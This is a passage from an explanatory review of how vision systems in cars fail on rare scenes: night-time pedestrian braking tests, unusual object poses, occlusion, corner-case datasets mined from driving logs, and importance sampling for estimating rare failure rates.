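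ACDC is less well controlled than ImageNet-C because the traffic changed between the two drives. Sakaridis and colleagues also kept only footage of intense bad weather, so the scores don't represent performance on an average rainy day.

### Braking for pedestrians at night

Track tests measure what a complete car does. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, has run several at night. Its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, which covers 2022 models, reports that most cars in the middle rating group avoided a crossing dummy at up to 40 km/h with high beams, but most struggled with low beams.

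Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested the effect of clothing. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. The street lighting was off, at 10 lux, or at 20 lux, the level US guidance recommends for crosswalks. The mannequin wore white, plain black, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers because they highlight the movements of walking.

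The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84 per cent of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Subaru Forester in 2 per cent. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the strips under any lighting, although both slowed for plain black clothing in some conditions. The Honda didn't slow for the reflective jacket either. For the Mazda, the effect of clothing depended strongly on the lighting.

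| Mannequin's clothing | Mazda's speed reduction, no street light | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips made the mannequin look like separate segments instead of a person. Overexposed strips against nearly black cloth could have the same effect in the camera image. The trials can't distinguish these explanations, but they show that the strips caused the failure, because the car, track and mannequin stayed the same.

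Radar didn't prevent these failures. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, and the Subaru, which relies on a pair of cameras, did best. A radar echo from a pedestrian is weak, and a system may wait for the camera to confirm it before braking.

Later that year, the American motoring organisation AAA ran a similar test for its report *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Engineers drove four cars at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road at night, with low beams and no street lighting. The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, whereas earlier versions of the same models had hit it in all 16 night runs in 2019. AAA then repeated the runs with the dummy in the fluorescent and reflective clothing that road workers wear.

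| Car | Avoided the dummy by day | At night | At night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At night, the Malibu and the Tesla did better with the clothing, while the Accord gave no warning and never braked. The totals, 12 and 13 out of 20, don't show these differences between the cars.

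The Accord reacted in three of five runs with ordinary clothing and in none of five with high-visibility clothing. With so few runs, all three reactions would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs one time in 12 even if clothing made no difference. The result is more convincing alongside the IIHS test, in which a different Honda also failed to slow for reflective clothing.

The Tesla's two daytime collisions are probably not perception failures. In every run, the car warned of the dummy from at least 23 metres away, but its emergency brakes never engaged. In three runs it slowed enough to avoid the dummy only because the driver released the accelerator after the warning. The collisions alone could therefore be mistaken for failures to detect the dummy.

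### Familiar objects at unfamiliar angles

A system can also fail when the light is good but the object is at an unusual angle. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire engine, against a plain background. The classifier Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83 per cent of the images that showed the objects in ordinary views. When the researchers chose positions and angles at random, the median share of correct labels per object fell to 3.09 per cent.

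That number overstates the effect of rotation because the random positions also put many objects far from the camera, where they looked small. Most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. In a separate experiment on rotation alone, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had classified correctly and found that turns of only 8 to 10 degrees could cause an error.

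Another network, ResNet-50, misclassified 99.4 per cent of the failed poses. This is not strong evidence of correlated failure, in which separate systems fail on the same inputs, because a network that fails on about 97 per cent of all poses would fail on most of these anyway. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different images, failed on 75.5 per cent, but that figure is difficult to interpret without its failure rate on random poses.

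Training on the failed poses didn't help much with other objects of the same class. The network seems to have learned how particular objects looked from particular angles, rather than a rule about rotation that it could apply to other fire engines. This is close to the pessimistic case in the theory, where rare inputs share nothing a network can use.

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) ran a related test with real photographs. They asked nearly 6,000 people to photograph household objects at home, and specified the room, rotation and viewpoint. A phone app showed how to hold each object. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. These covered 313 classes, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. On those 113 classes, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Fine-tuning one network on 64 ObjectNet images per class raised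 its accuracy only from 29 to 50 per cent.

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the three factors they controlled, with gaps between the best and worst settings of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Their method makes these gaps unreliable. For each class, they ranked the settings from best to worst, then averaged the ranked results across classes. This produces a gap even when the settings make no difference, because some setting will come out best by chance. Each class has about 160 photographs, or about 40 for each of the four rooms. For a class with 29 per cent accuracy, chance alone would separate the best room from the worst by about 15 points on average, as much as the reported effect of background. The overall drop is real, but the breakdown provides little evidence of its causes.

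The drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet has also shrunk, from over 40 points to about 9. DINOv3 scores 88.4 per cent on ImageNet and 79.0 on ObjectNet. PEcore, a model that learns from images and their captions, scores 89.3 and 80.2. These models trained on far more images than the 2019 networks, and those images probably include many more chairs on their sides. That would make the test less novel without making the models better at poses absent from their training data.

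### How people do on the same images

In a preliminary check by Barbu and colleagues, seven people identified about 95 per cent of the objects in ObjectNet. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared people and networks more carefully in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, and asked people and networks to choose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50 per cent. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9 per cent of the rotated objects, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best of five pure vision networks.

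Another network, EfficientNet, had got nearly half of the rotated images wrong, so the selection of images makes the test unfair to networks. On the images EfficientNet had got right, the best network scored 82 per cent and people nearly 100. The selection therefore affects the size of the human advantage but doesn't fully explain it.

People lost much of this advantage when they had little time. Ollikka and colleagues showed each image for 40 or 150 milliseconds and then covered it with a noise pattern. People's accuracy on rotated objects fell towards that of the networks, while their accuracy on upright objects fell much less. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* describes a related finding, that the time people need to recognise an object increases in proportion to its rotation.

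 That 2022 paper suggests that the brain processes a difficult image in several passes, whereas most vision networks make only one.

Even when short of time, people made different mistakes from the networks. This somewhat supports having a human supervise a system, since the two won't always miss the same object. It also means that an engineer can't find a network's weak points by asking which scenes people find difficult.

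One general-purpose model in the study, Gemini 1.5 Flash, nearly matched people on the rotated objects, scoring 97.7 per cent. Judging an object's rotation is harder than naming the object. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 vision-language models detected that an object had turned in 87.8 per cent of cases, but when they had to compare the turn with 90 degrees, they were right 37.9 per cent of the time, little better than the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. People scored 93.3 per cent on the same comparison.

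*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a study of nine pretrained models, distinguishes uncommon viewpoints from accidental ones, such as a painting viewed edge-on. Training data can make an uncommon view familiar to a model, but no one can tell what a painting depicts from its edge.

### Partly hidden objects

People on roads are often partly hidden by other objects, and a simple scoring rule shows how this can make a detector miss them. Suppose a person's head, torso, arms and legs each contribute two points, and the detector reports a person at three points or more. If a wall hides the arms and legs, the head and torso still contribute four points, which should be enough. But a standard network doesn't represent the wall as being in front of the person, so it may treat the bricks as evidence against arms and legs and subtract a point for each. The total then falls to two, and the detector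 reports nothing.

In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Kortylewski, He and colleagues built a network that assesses whether each part of an image is better explained as part of the object or as something in front of it. If something in front is the better explanation, the network doesn't count that part of the image against the object. It classified partly hidden objects more reliably than a standard network, which did poorly even after training on heavily hidden objects. A successor, *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020), applied the approach to detection. Both studies predate models such as DINOv3, so they are more useful for explaining the mechanism than for measuring how current systems perform.

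An object can be partly hidden in many ways, which helps explain why training on hidden objects didn't solve the problem. If an object has ten parts and each can be visible or hidden, there are 1,024 patterns, before counting the different things that might be in front of it. Partly hidden pedestrians are common, but many of the individual patterns are rare.

Detectors often draw several boxes around one object, so many detectors delete any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. In a crowd, where one pedestrian may stand in front of another, this step can delete the correct box for one of them.

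A tracker can help during occlusion by keeping a record, or track, of a person the system has already detected. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second takes 3.3 seconds to pass behind a five-metre van. The tracker can use their last speed and direction to predict where they will reappear. If its speed estimate is off by 0.3 metres per second, the prediction will be off by about a metre, and by more if the person stops or turns back. If tracks are kept for longer, the car may also brake for people who are no longer there.

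Remembering earlier frames doesn't help a system detect a child who has been hidden behind a parked vehicle all along, as in a 2026 collision in Santa Monica. At 40 km/h, a car covers 11 metres a second and needs about 7 metres to stop under hard braking. If the child comes into view one second before the car would reach them, the system has about 4 metres, or slightly less than 0.4 seconds, to detect the child and start braking. At ten frames a second, that is three or four frames, and a tracker that waits for three bounding boxes before confirming an object uses almost all of them. Even a perfect detector would have little time, so the car's speed before the child appears matters as much as its perception.

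### When conditions combine

Most of these experiments change one condition at a time, but several often occur together on the road. Because detectors use thresholds, combined conditions can cause more misses than the sum of those they cause separately. For example, a pedestrian might score 0.8 in good conditions, with a detection threshold of 0.5. If rain and dusk each lower the score by 0.2, the detector will find the pedestrian in separate tests of rain and dusk, but miss the pedestrian when both are present and the score falls to 0.4.

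There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Sakaridis and colleagues deliberately recorded each condition on its own in ACDC. *BTSeg* (2023) also uses a test set that includes combinations such as rain at night, and describes it as more challenging than ACDC. But the two sets contain different scenes from different places, so a lower score on the combined set wouldn't show how much of the drop came from combining conditions.

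Kidd and Spivey tested lighting and clothing in every combination. For the Mazda, starting from black clothing and no street light, 20 lux of lighting added 54 percentage points to the speed reduction, and the reflective jacket added 23. But when the jacket was added under the lighting, the speed reduction fell from 84 to 62 per cent, whereas summing the separate effects would predict a complete stop. The exact numbers are uncertain because each combination had at most six trials, but the results show that it is risky to predict a combination from separate tests.

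### From a weakness to a failure rate

These experiments estimate how often a system fails on one kind of scene. Its overall error rate also depends on how often a car encounters that kind of scene, which the experiments don't measure. If a system misses every pedestrian with reflective strips, and one in 1,000 pedestrians at night wears them, the strips add 0.1 percentage points to its miss rate at night. If one in ten wears them, as might happen near roadworks, they add 10 points, even though the track result is the same.

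According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall. Kidd and Spivey add that earlier research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night, and that nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in the dark. The night-time weakness found in track tests therefore affects a large share of the most serious crashes. Low visibility also matters for more automated systems, and US regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in glare and fog.

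The error rates may not carry over to the road either. ACDC's intense weather and the poses that EfficientNet got wrong make systems look worse than a random sample would. Standard mannequins could make them look better. Kidd and Spivey warn that manufacturers may design their systems too narrowly around the mannequins that testing organisations use. If they do, a car that stops every time on the track could still miss real people who look different.

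## Corner cases collected from recorded driving

Recordings from real roads contain people and objects that track tests leave out, but the rare ones are hard to find. A fleet that drives a million miles at an average of 25 miles an hour records 40,000 hours of video, so developers search the recordings with software and ask people to check the results.

### How developers search a driving log

A car can't upload everything it records, so its software can save a short clip when something suggests trouble, such as hard braking, a driver taking over, or two sensors disagreeing. If lidar measures a solid shape ahead and the camera detector reports nothing there, at least one of them is probably wrong. These triggers miss some failures. Hard braking saves a clip when a driver notices a pedestrian late, but if the car fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to step back, there may be no hard braking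 to trigger a recording.

Developers can also score every recorded object for rarity. Jiang and colleagues, who looked for objects on which five detectors disagreed, built a second method that estimates rarity directly. They took the list of numbers $x$ with which a detector represents an object internally and fitted a probability model to these lists. The rarity score is

$$r = -\log p(x) ,$$

so an ordinary saloon scores low, because thousands of other cars have similar numbers, and a flatbed trailer scores high. They selected 1,268 objects in several ways, had people label them, and retrained the detector each time.

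| How they selected objects | Average precision, large vehicles | Average precision, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 35.5 | 87.3 |
| Largest errors, judged against the true labels | 34.1 | 86.5 |
| Largest predicted size | 49.8 | 86.5 |
| Rarity score | 48.3 | 88.2 |

Choosing the detector's worst errors didn't help, probably because many of them were on hard objects that the detector would still get wrong with more labels. The size rule worked well on large vehicles but not on the rest. The rarity score did nearly as well on large vehicles without using their size. Its selections still need human checking, because some of the "rarest" objects were boxes that annotators had drawn in the wrong place.

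Text search can find corner cases in recorded driving without relying on an earlier failure. A vision-language model turns images and phrases into lists of numbers that are close together when the image matches the phrase, so a computer can rank millions of frames by how well they match "person in a dinosaur costume". Mobileye was searching about 200 petabytes of driving data by text in January 2022. Compound descriptions are harder to search for. Kognic's *Scaling curation for fleet data* gives the example of a light turning green for cars just as a pedestrian starts to cross too late, where many of the top results match only part of the query. Kognic sells data-curation services, but the problem is plausible because a frame with the crossing and the green light already matches most of the description.

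A slower option is to have a vision-language model describe each clip and rate how unusual it is. This can pick up events that develop over several seconds. Because it takes more compute per clip, developers often filter the recordings first.

### Meteor, from one failure to a class of failures

Mobileye's Meteor, which the company presented in May 2026, combines several of these methods. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that common scenes drown out what a network could learn from rare ones, and Meteor is their way of concentrating training on the rare ones. It uses an index of millions of hours of driving, in which each clip has a written description, a set of ratings and a list of numbers for similarity search. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the following cycle:

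1. **Name the failure.** A vision-language model examines scenes in the training set that the driving model got wrong, and proposes a cause. In their example, the driving model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs before it gives a pedestrian a high score.
2. **Retrieve variations.** The tool searches the index for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If there are too few real examples, it can generate more.
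3. **Check that the failure recurs.** The tool runs the driving model on the retrieved scenes. If the loss is significantly higher than the model's average loss, it accepts the proposed cause.
4. **Retrain.** The retrieved scenes go into the training data, and the cycle starts again.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this scenario boosting, and write its objective as

$$\min_\theta \, \max_s \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim G(s)}\,[\ell(\theta, z)] .$$

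Each scenario $s$ has a description in words and a source of variations, $G(s)$. Each variation $z$ consists of an input and its correct answer, and ℓ is the loss on $z$ for a network with weights θ. Meteor averages the loss within each scenario and picks the scenario with the highest average. Training then reduces that average.

The inner average removes one-off errors. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian whose legs are hidden, and "misses" a car because an annotator drew a box on an empty road. Both have a loss of 1. An objective based on the worst single example would treat them alike, and training on the second would make the network detect cars that aren't there. Meteor instead retrieves, say, 200 similar scenes for each. If the network fails on 120 of the pedestrians and 4 of the empty roads, the averages are 0.6 and 0.02, and only the pedestrians go into training.

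The objective ignores how often a scenario occurs. This keeps rare scenarios from disappearing into an average, but it also ranks a scenario that cars encounter once a decade equally with one they encounter daily. The objective also leaves out real failures that happen not to recur. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) says that the tool doesn't target "black swans", chance combinations of rare conditions that nobody could realistically train against. These combinations can still cause crashes, and together they could make up a noticeable share of the risk.

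The check in step 3 may also accept wrong explanations. According to the description, the tool re-ranks the search results and chooses the "most informative" before testing the network on them. If these tend to be scenes on which the network does badly, the loss will be high even when the proposed cause is wrong. A test at the usual 5 per cent level would also accept about 50 of 1,000 wrong explanations by chance. Retesting each accepted explanation on a fresh, random sample of matching scenes would catch most of these mistakes.

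All of this comes from the company itself, and neither post gives detection rates from before and after a Meteor cycle. The best quantitative evidence for the general approach still comes from Jiang and colleagues, who selected objects by a rarity score and did not use an agent to propose causes.

### CODA

To build *CODA*, the first large public collection of real road corner cases, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched a million scenes from Chinese cities for objects that lidar had measured but a camera detector didn't recognise. Their software removed the ground from the lidar data, grouped the remaining points into objects, and discarded buildings, vegetation and anything the camera detector had recognised as a common road user. This left about 10 per cent of the scenes, and people kept 1,057 of them. Scenes from two smaller datasets brought the collection to 1,500 scenes and 5,937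 objects, including dogs and pushchairs.

Most of the objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which aren't rare on real roads. They count as corner cases because the usual datasets don't label them. A detector trained on those datasets learns to treat a cone as background, so part of its poor performance comes from the missing labels.

The best detector found 58 per cent of objects in common classes and 18 per cent of the others, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the object by at least half. On a stricter measure that averages over several degrees of overlap, its detection rate was 12.8 per cent for all corner cases and 40.4 per cent for the ordinary driving images in its own dataset. The detectors date from 2022, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) describes a successor, CODA-LM, which tests vision-language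 models on corner cases by asking them to describe the scene and suggest how to drive.

### Waymo's long-tail dataset

Later collections also test the driving decision. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) published 4,021 20-second segments from Waymo's logs in *WOD-E2E*. They wrote selection rules for categories such as cyclists losing control, animals on the road, and emergency vehicles blocking the way. The rules use labels that Waymo's software produces automatically. For one category, "Spotlight", they used Google's Gemini model to search for particular rare objects.

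In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the rules selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent. Reviewers kept 30 per cent of those, or about 0.03 per cent of the total. They checked only what the rules had selected, so this figure is closer to a lower bound on how often long-tail scenes occur in daily driving, although Xu and colleagues present it as the actual frequency. Even if the reviewers had also checked 1,000 random miles from the rejected material and found no such scenes, up to 0.3 per cent of the rejected miles could still contain them at 95 per cent confidence, which is ten times the share that the search found.

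To score a model, Xu and colleagues chose the moment in each segment when the car had to make a decision, and had people rate three possible paths from 0 to 10. If the model's path stays within a set distance of a rated path, it receives that rating. Beyond that distance the score becomes

$$s \times 0.1^{\,e-1} ,$$

where $s$ is the rating and $e$ is the error divided by the permitted distance. For example, at normal driving speeds the path may be 1 metre off to the side after three seconds. A model that is 1.2 metres from a path rated 10 scores 6.3 at that point. The model gets the best score that any of the three paths gives it, averaged over two points in time, and never less than 4.

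The best scores have risen slowly. *Poutine* (2025), which won Waymo's 2025 challenge, scored 7.99. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May, and Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, reached 8.135 in October. *Poutine* reports that the path the recorded car took scores only 8.13 on the validation set. The test set has different scenes, but the best models now appear to roughly match the recorded driving on this measure, which leaves little room to show further progress.

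Matching that score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test covers one five-second plan, which no car then follows. *Poutine* also used the score as a training reward, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that this kind of training can overfit to a metric's thresholds. The dataset is also an imperfect test of perception, because reviewers were told to choose a frame in which the recorded car had already begun to respond, and the models receive the car's recent path, speed and acceleration. If the car is already braking, a model may plan to brake without having recognised the hazard.

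The dataset contains no ordinary scenes, so it can't be used to compare performance on ordinary and rare ones. The closest available comparison is within the long tail, where the smaller *DriveMA* model scored 8.060 over all categories and 7.251 on Spotlight. In one of Waymo's own tests, training on the collected scenes raised a simple model's score only modestly, from 7.14 to 7.22.

### nuReasoning

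Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model for most of the selection in *nuReasoning*, which comes from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Motional, a developer of driverless taxis. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated more than 100,000 30-second clips from 1 to 10, using one front-camera frame per second. An unusual object could earn a clip a high rating only if it made the car do something, such as brake, yield or change lanes. People reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72 per cent of them.

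The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each. Only 0.4 per cent, or about 80 clips, are rated 9 or 10, the range for imminent collisions and highly unusual hazards.

In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, written for Motional, Kannan (2026) says the clips came from 10,000 hours of human driving. They total about 105 hours, or 1 per cent of that driving.

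| Collection | Selection rule | Share of the recordings kept |
|---|---|---|
| CODA | Lidar measures an object that a camera detector doesn't recognise | 0.1% of scenes in its main source |
| Waymo | Rules for each category, and some text search | 0.03% of miles in a trial |
| nuReasoning | Gemini rates the clip 5 or higher, and the car reacts | 1% of hours |

The last two shares differ by a factor of about 35. Unusual scenes are unlikely to be 35 times as common on Motional's routes as on Waymo's, so most of the difference probably comes from what each team counted and how it cut the clips. None of these figures measures how often dangerous scenes occur.

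Huang and colleagues score a planned path from 0 to 100, with heavy penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Their best model scored 73.09. To compare rare and ordinary driving, they trained the same design on NAVSIM, a benchmark of mostly ordinary scenes, and tested it on nuReasoning. It scored 52.63, while a version trained the same way on nuReasoning scored 64.98. Their best nuReasoning model scored 72.73 on NAVSIM, while the model trained on NAVSIM scored 81.95. Scores fell in both directions, so part of the loss must come from differences in cameras, places or scoring rather than from rarity.

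### Unusual objects in unusual weather

Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an image with low probability under the training data, and they tested whether software can recognise such images automatically. They averaged a network's internal features over each image and calculated how probable the result was, given the clear daytime streets in the network's training data. They then added simulated fog to the same kind of street scene. They also added it to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles placed on roads, to create Foggy Lost and Found. The table gives visibility by the 5 per cent contrast rule.

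| Visibility | Foggy street image ranked as more unusual than a clear one | Segmentation score on foggy streets | Precision on obstacles, network U3HS | Precision on obstacles, network P2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | – | – | 55.8 | 66.6 |
| 600 m | 68% | 75.8 | 51.7 | 67.6 |
| 300 m | 87% | 73.6 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| 150 m | 98.5% | 68.5 | 50.1 | 69.6 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the second column. The method had trouble recognising light fog, but light fog also did little harm to segmentation (the P2F network's scores are shown). Combining fog with strange objects reduced one network's precision, while the other network did slightly better in fog. So two unusual conditions don't always make each other worse, at least when the fog is simulated.

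The method ranked images from A2D2, which shows ordinary German driving recorded with different cameras, as more unusual than the training images over 99 per cent of the time. A developer who used it to search a log could therefore find thousands of harmless images from a new camera ranked above an image of a street in light fog.

### What the search leaves out

CODA provides a rare measurement of how many corner cases a search misses. Li and colleagues tested their lidar method on 309 hand-picked scenes. Even when a box had to overlap an object by only 30 per cent to count as a detection, the method found only 64 per cent of the large corner cases and 40 per cent of the medium-sized ones. The method also removes the ground from the lidar data, so it can easily miss flat hazards such as a metal sheet lying on the road.

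The selection rule in nuReasoning creates a different gap. If a driver fails to notice a hazard and gets past it by luck, the car doesn't react, so the clip will probably receive a low rating. The same rule applied to an automated car would tend to discard cases where perception failed completely. Screening one front-camera frame per second can also miss a child who is visible for half a second or a cyclist who approaches from the side.

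Such gaps can bias scores in either direction. The main part of CODA contains objects that one detector had missed, which makes other detectors look worse. The detector that scored 12.8 per cent on the whole collection scored 10.2 on that part. Screening with a vision-language model may instead inflate scores. If Gemini doesn't flag an object as unusual, the scene never reaches the test, and a driving model built on a similar vision-language model may well have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that human checking can't eliminate the screening model's bias. Xu and colleagues report that Gemini rated their scenes as rarer than those in other datasets, but they had also used Gemini to help find some of their scenes.

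The mix of scenes affects the results too. Roadworks make up a large share of nuReasoning. When Huang and colleagues limited them to 20 per cent of the training clips, the best model's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. The smaller training set explains some of the drop, but the test set still had its full share of roadworks. A developer needs a random sample of driving to measure how often each kind of scene occurs, because neither a collection nor a track test provides that frequency.

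Publishing a case also changes its value as a test. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, a scene stops being a corner case once it enters the training data. CODA's images came from public datasets, so a newer model may have trained on them. Waymo withholds the answers for its test segments, and nuReasoning has 1,000 private clips. These measures protect the test, but teams can still tune their models to the published examples. Good results on newly recorded scenes would be stronger evidence that a weakness is gone.

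### Can anyone list the whole tail?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". Kannan writes that there are far too many edge cases to devise a protocol for each one. The two statements are partly compatible, since an automatic search doesn't require anyone to think of each case in advance.

The Mobileye claim is partly true by definition, because its framework defines a reproducible error as one that the agent can name. Some errors recur without having a useful name. In Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, for example, slight turns misled the network, but a written description of the scene would probably be the same before and after the turn.

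Combinations are a greater obstacle. With 100 kinds of object, 10 kinds of weather and light, 10 positions and 10 degrees of occlusion, there are 100,000 scenarios. Testing each on 200 examples would take 20 million scenes, and most combinations would have no recorded examples. A list is manageable only if most failures depend on one or two factors, so that a fix for people whose legs are hidden works in any weather and for any clothing. Whether failures do again depends on how much rare scenes have in common.

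The collections give little sign that the list of corner cases ends. CODA has 34 classes, some with only a few examples. One of the 34 is a miscellaneous class for objects that annotators couldn't recognise or categorise. Gemini's instructions for nuReasoning also include an "other" category.

A developer could test the claim by freezing the list of named failures on one date and sorting the next year's failures into it. If nearly all fitted, the list would be close to complete for that fleet and its roads, and the share that didn't fit would help to estimate the unseen mass. The classes would have to be narrow, because "unusual object in the road" covers almost anything. One way to check a class is to see whether retraining on its old examples also fixes its new ones. Mobileye probably has enough data for this test, with daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, but its posts on Meteor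 don't include such a count.

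## Simulated driving and altered scenes

Testers can create a rare scene instead of searching recordings for one. In a simulator, they can put a child behind every parked van without endangering anybody. They can also edit a hazard into a real photograph or have a video model generate the whole scene.

Simulating ordinary traffic isn't enough to measure rare failures, because events that are rare on the road are equally rare in the simulator. If a car fails in a fraction $\mu$ of runs, the chance error in the measured rate after $n$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{n\mu}$ of the rate itself. For a failure that happens once in a million runs, reducing this error to 1 per cent takes 10 billion runs, as *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out.

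### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing mostly on rare cases and reweighting the results to recover the rate in ordinary use. Suppose a lorry lies on its side in 1 of every 100,000 scenes on real roads, and a tester puts one in 1 of every 10 simulated scenes. In 10,000 scenes the car encounters 1,000 such lorries and fails to detect 200 of them. The raw failure rate, 2 per cent, is far too high because the lorries appeared 10,000 times too often. Each failure therefore gets a weight equal to the true probability of the hazard divided by its probability in the test:

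$$w = \frac{1/100{,}000}{1/10} = \frac{1}{10{,}000} , \qquad \text{estimated rate} = \frac{200 \times w}{10{,}000} = 0.000002 .$$

That is two failures per million scenes, the expected rate for a car that misses a fifth of the lorries. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need about 100 million scenes to see 200 failures. The chance error is about 7 per cent either way.

The general argument takes one line. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ on the road, $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $f(x)$ the probability that the car fails in it. Then

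$$\mu = \sum_x p(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) ,$$

so averaging the weighted failures over scenes drawn from $q$ gives the true rate. The only condition is that $q(x)$ is above zero wherever failures can occur. The arithmetic would be the same for queries to a language model.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied this method to cars changing lanes. Choosing $q$ is difficult. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the ideal test would contain only failures, in the same proportions as on the road. Nobody knows this distribution in advance, so the testing software has to learn it from failures it has already found. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that it needs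 many of them.

The tester also has to know $p$. If lorries actually lie on their sides in 1 of every 10,000 scenes, the estimate above is ten times too low, and more runs won't correct it. A developer can estimate from recordings how often drivers brake or change lanes, but may have only a few examples of each unusual object, which makes its frequency much harder to estimate.

### When the test leaves out a hazard

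Suppose the same car misses every pedestrian in a full-body costume, that such pedestrians also appear in 1 of every 100,000 scenes, and that the simulator contains no costumes. The true failure rate is then 12 per million scenes. The test still gives 2 per million, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 2.3, and more runs would only narrow the interval around 2.

This can happen even when the test could in principle produce the missing hazard. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a single quantity that follows a standard bell curve, where the system fails at both extremes. Suppose it fails above 4 (probability 0.00003) and below −3 (probability 0.00135), and a tester who knows only about the upper region centres the test on 4. Values below −3 remain possible, so the formula's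 condition holds and the estimate is correct on average. But one turns up only about once in 800 billion runs, with a weight of at least 485 million. Almost every experiment will therefore miss the lower region and estimate the failure probability as 0.00003, when the true value is about 44 times as high. The calculated margin of error won't reveal the mistake, because it comes from the same runs.

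Arief and colleagues propose training a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures, then estimating an upper limit on their probability. The limit is guaranteed only if every input more extreme than one that causes a failure also causes a failure. Perception doesn't always meet this condition. In Kidd and Spivey's track tests, a reflective jacket helped the Mazda in the dark but hindered it under bright street lighting.

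### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated cars to endanger the car under test. Each simulated car chooses an action every tenth of a second, and a run's weight is the product of the weights of all these choices. Small changes compound, so a weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to almost 14,000, and an estimate built from such weights would be erratic.

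To avoid this, they let nearly all the traffic behave as it does in recorded driving. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. All other choices keep a weight of 1. They train the network with reinforcement learning, using a reward that rises as the crash-rate estimate becomes less variable.

Most moments in traffic provide no information about crashes, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined the critical moments that remained. This is the "dense" part of the method, and it resembles the filtering that Liu and Feng analysed. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, the method removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on that task.

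The table gives the number of runs needed to bring the confidence interval within 30 per cent of the estimate on either side.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
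| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car running the open-source system Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The figures for ordinary traffic there must have been calculated, since measuring them would have required driving round a track 25 million times.

To check the method, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million motorway runs in ordinary traffic. The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as the ordinary traffic, but the two crash rates agreed after weighting. The ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes, so a bias of 20 per cent could easily have gone undetected.

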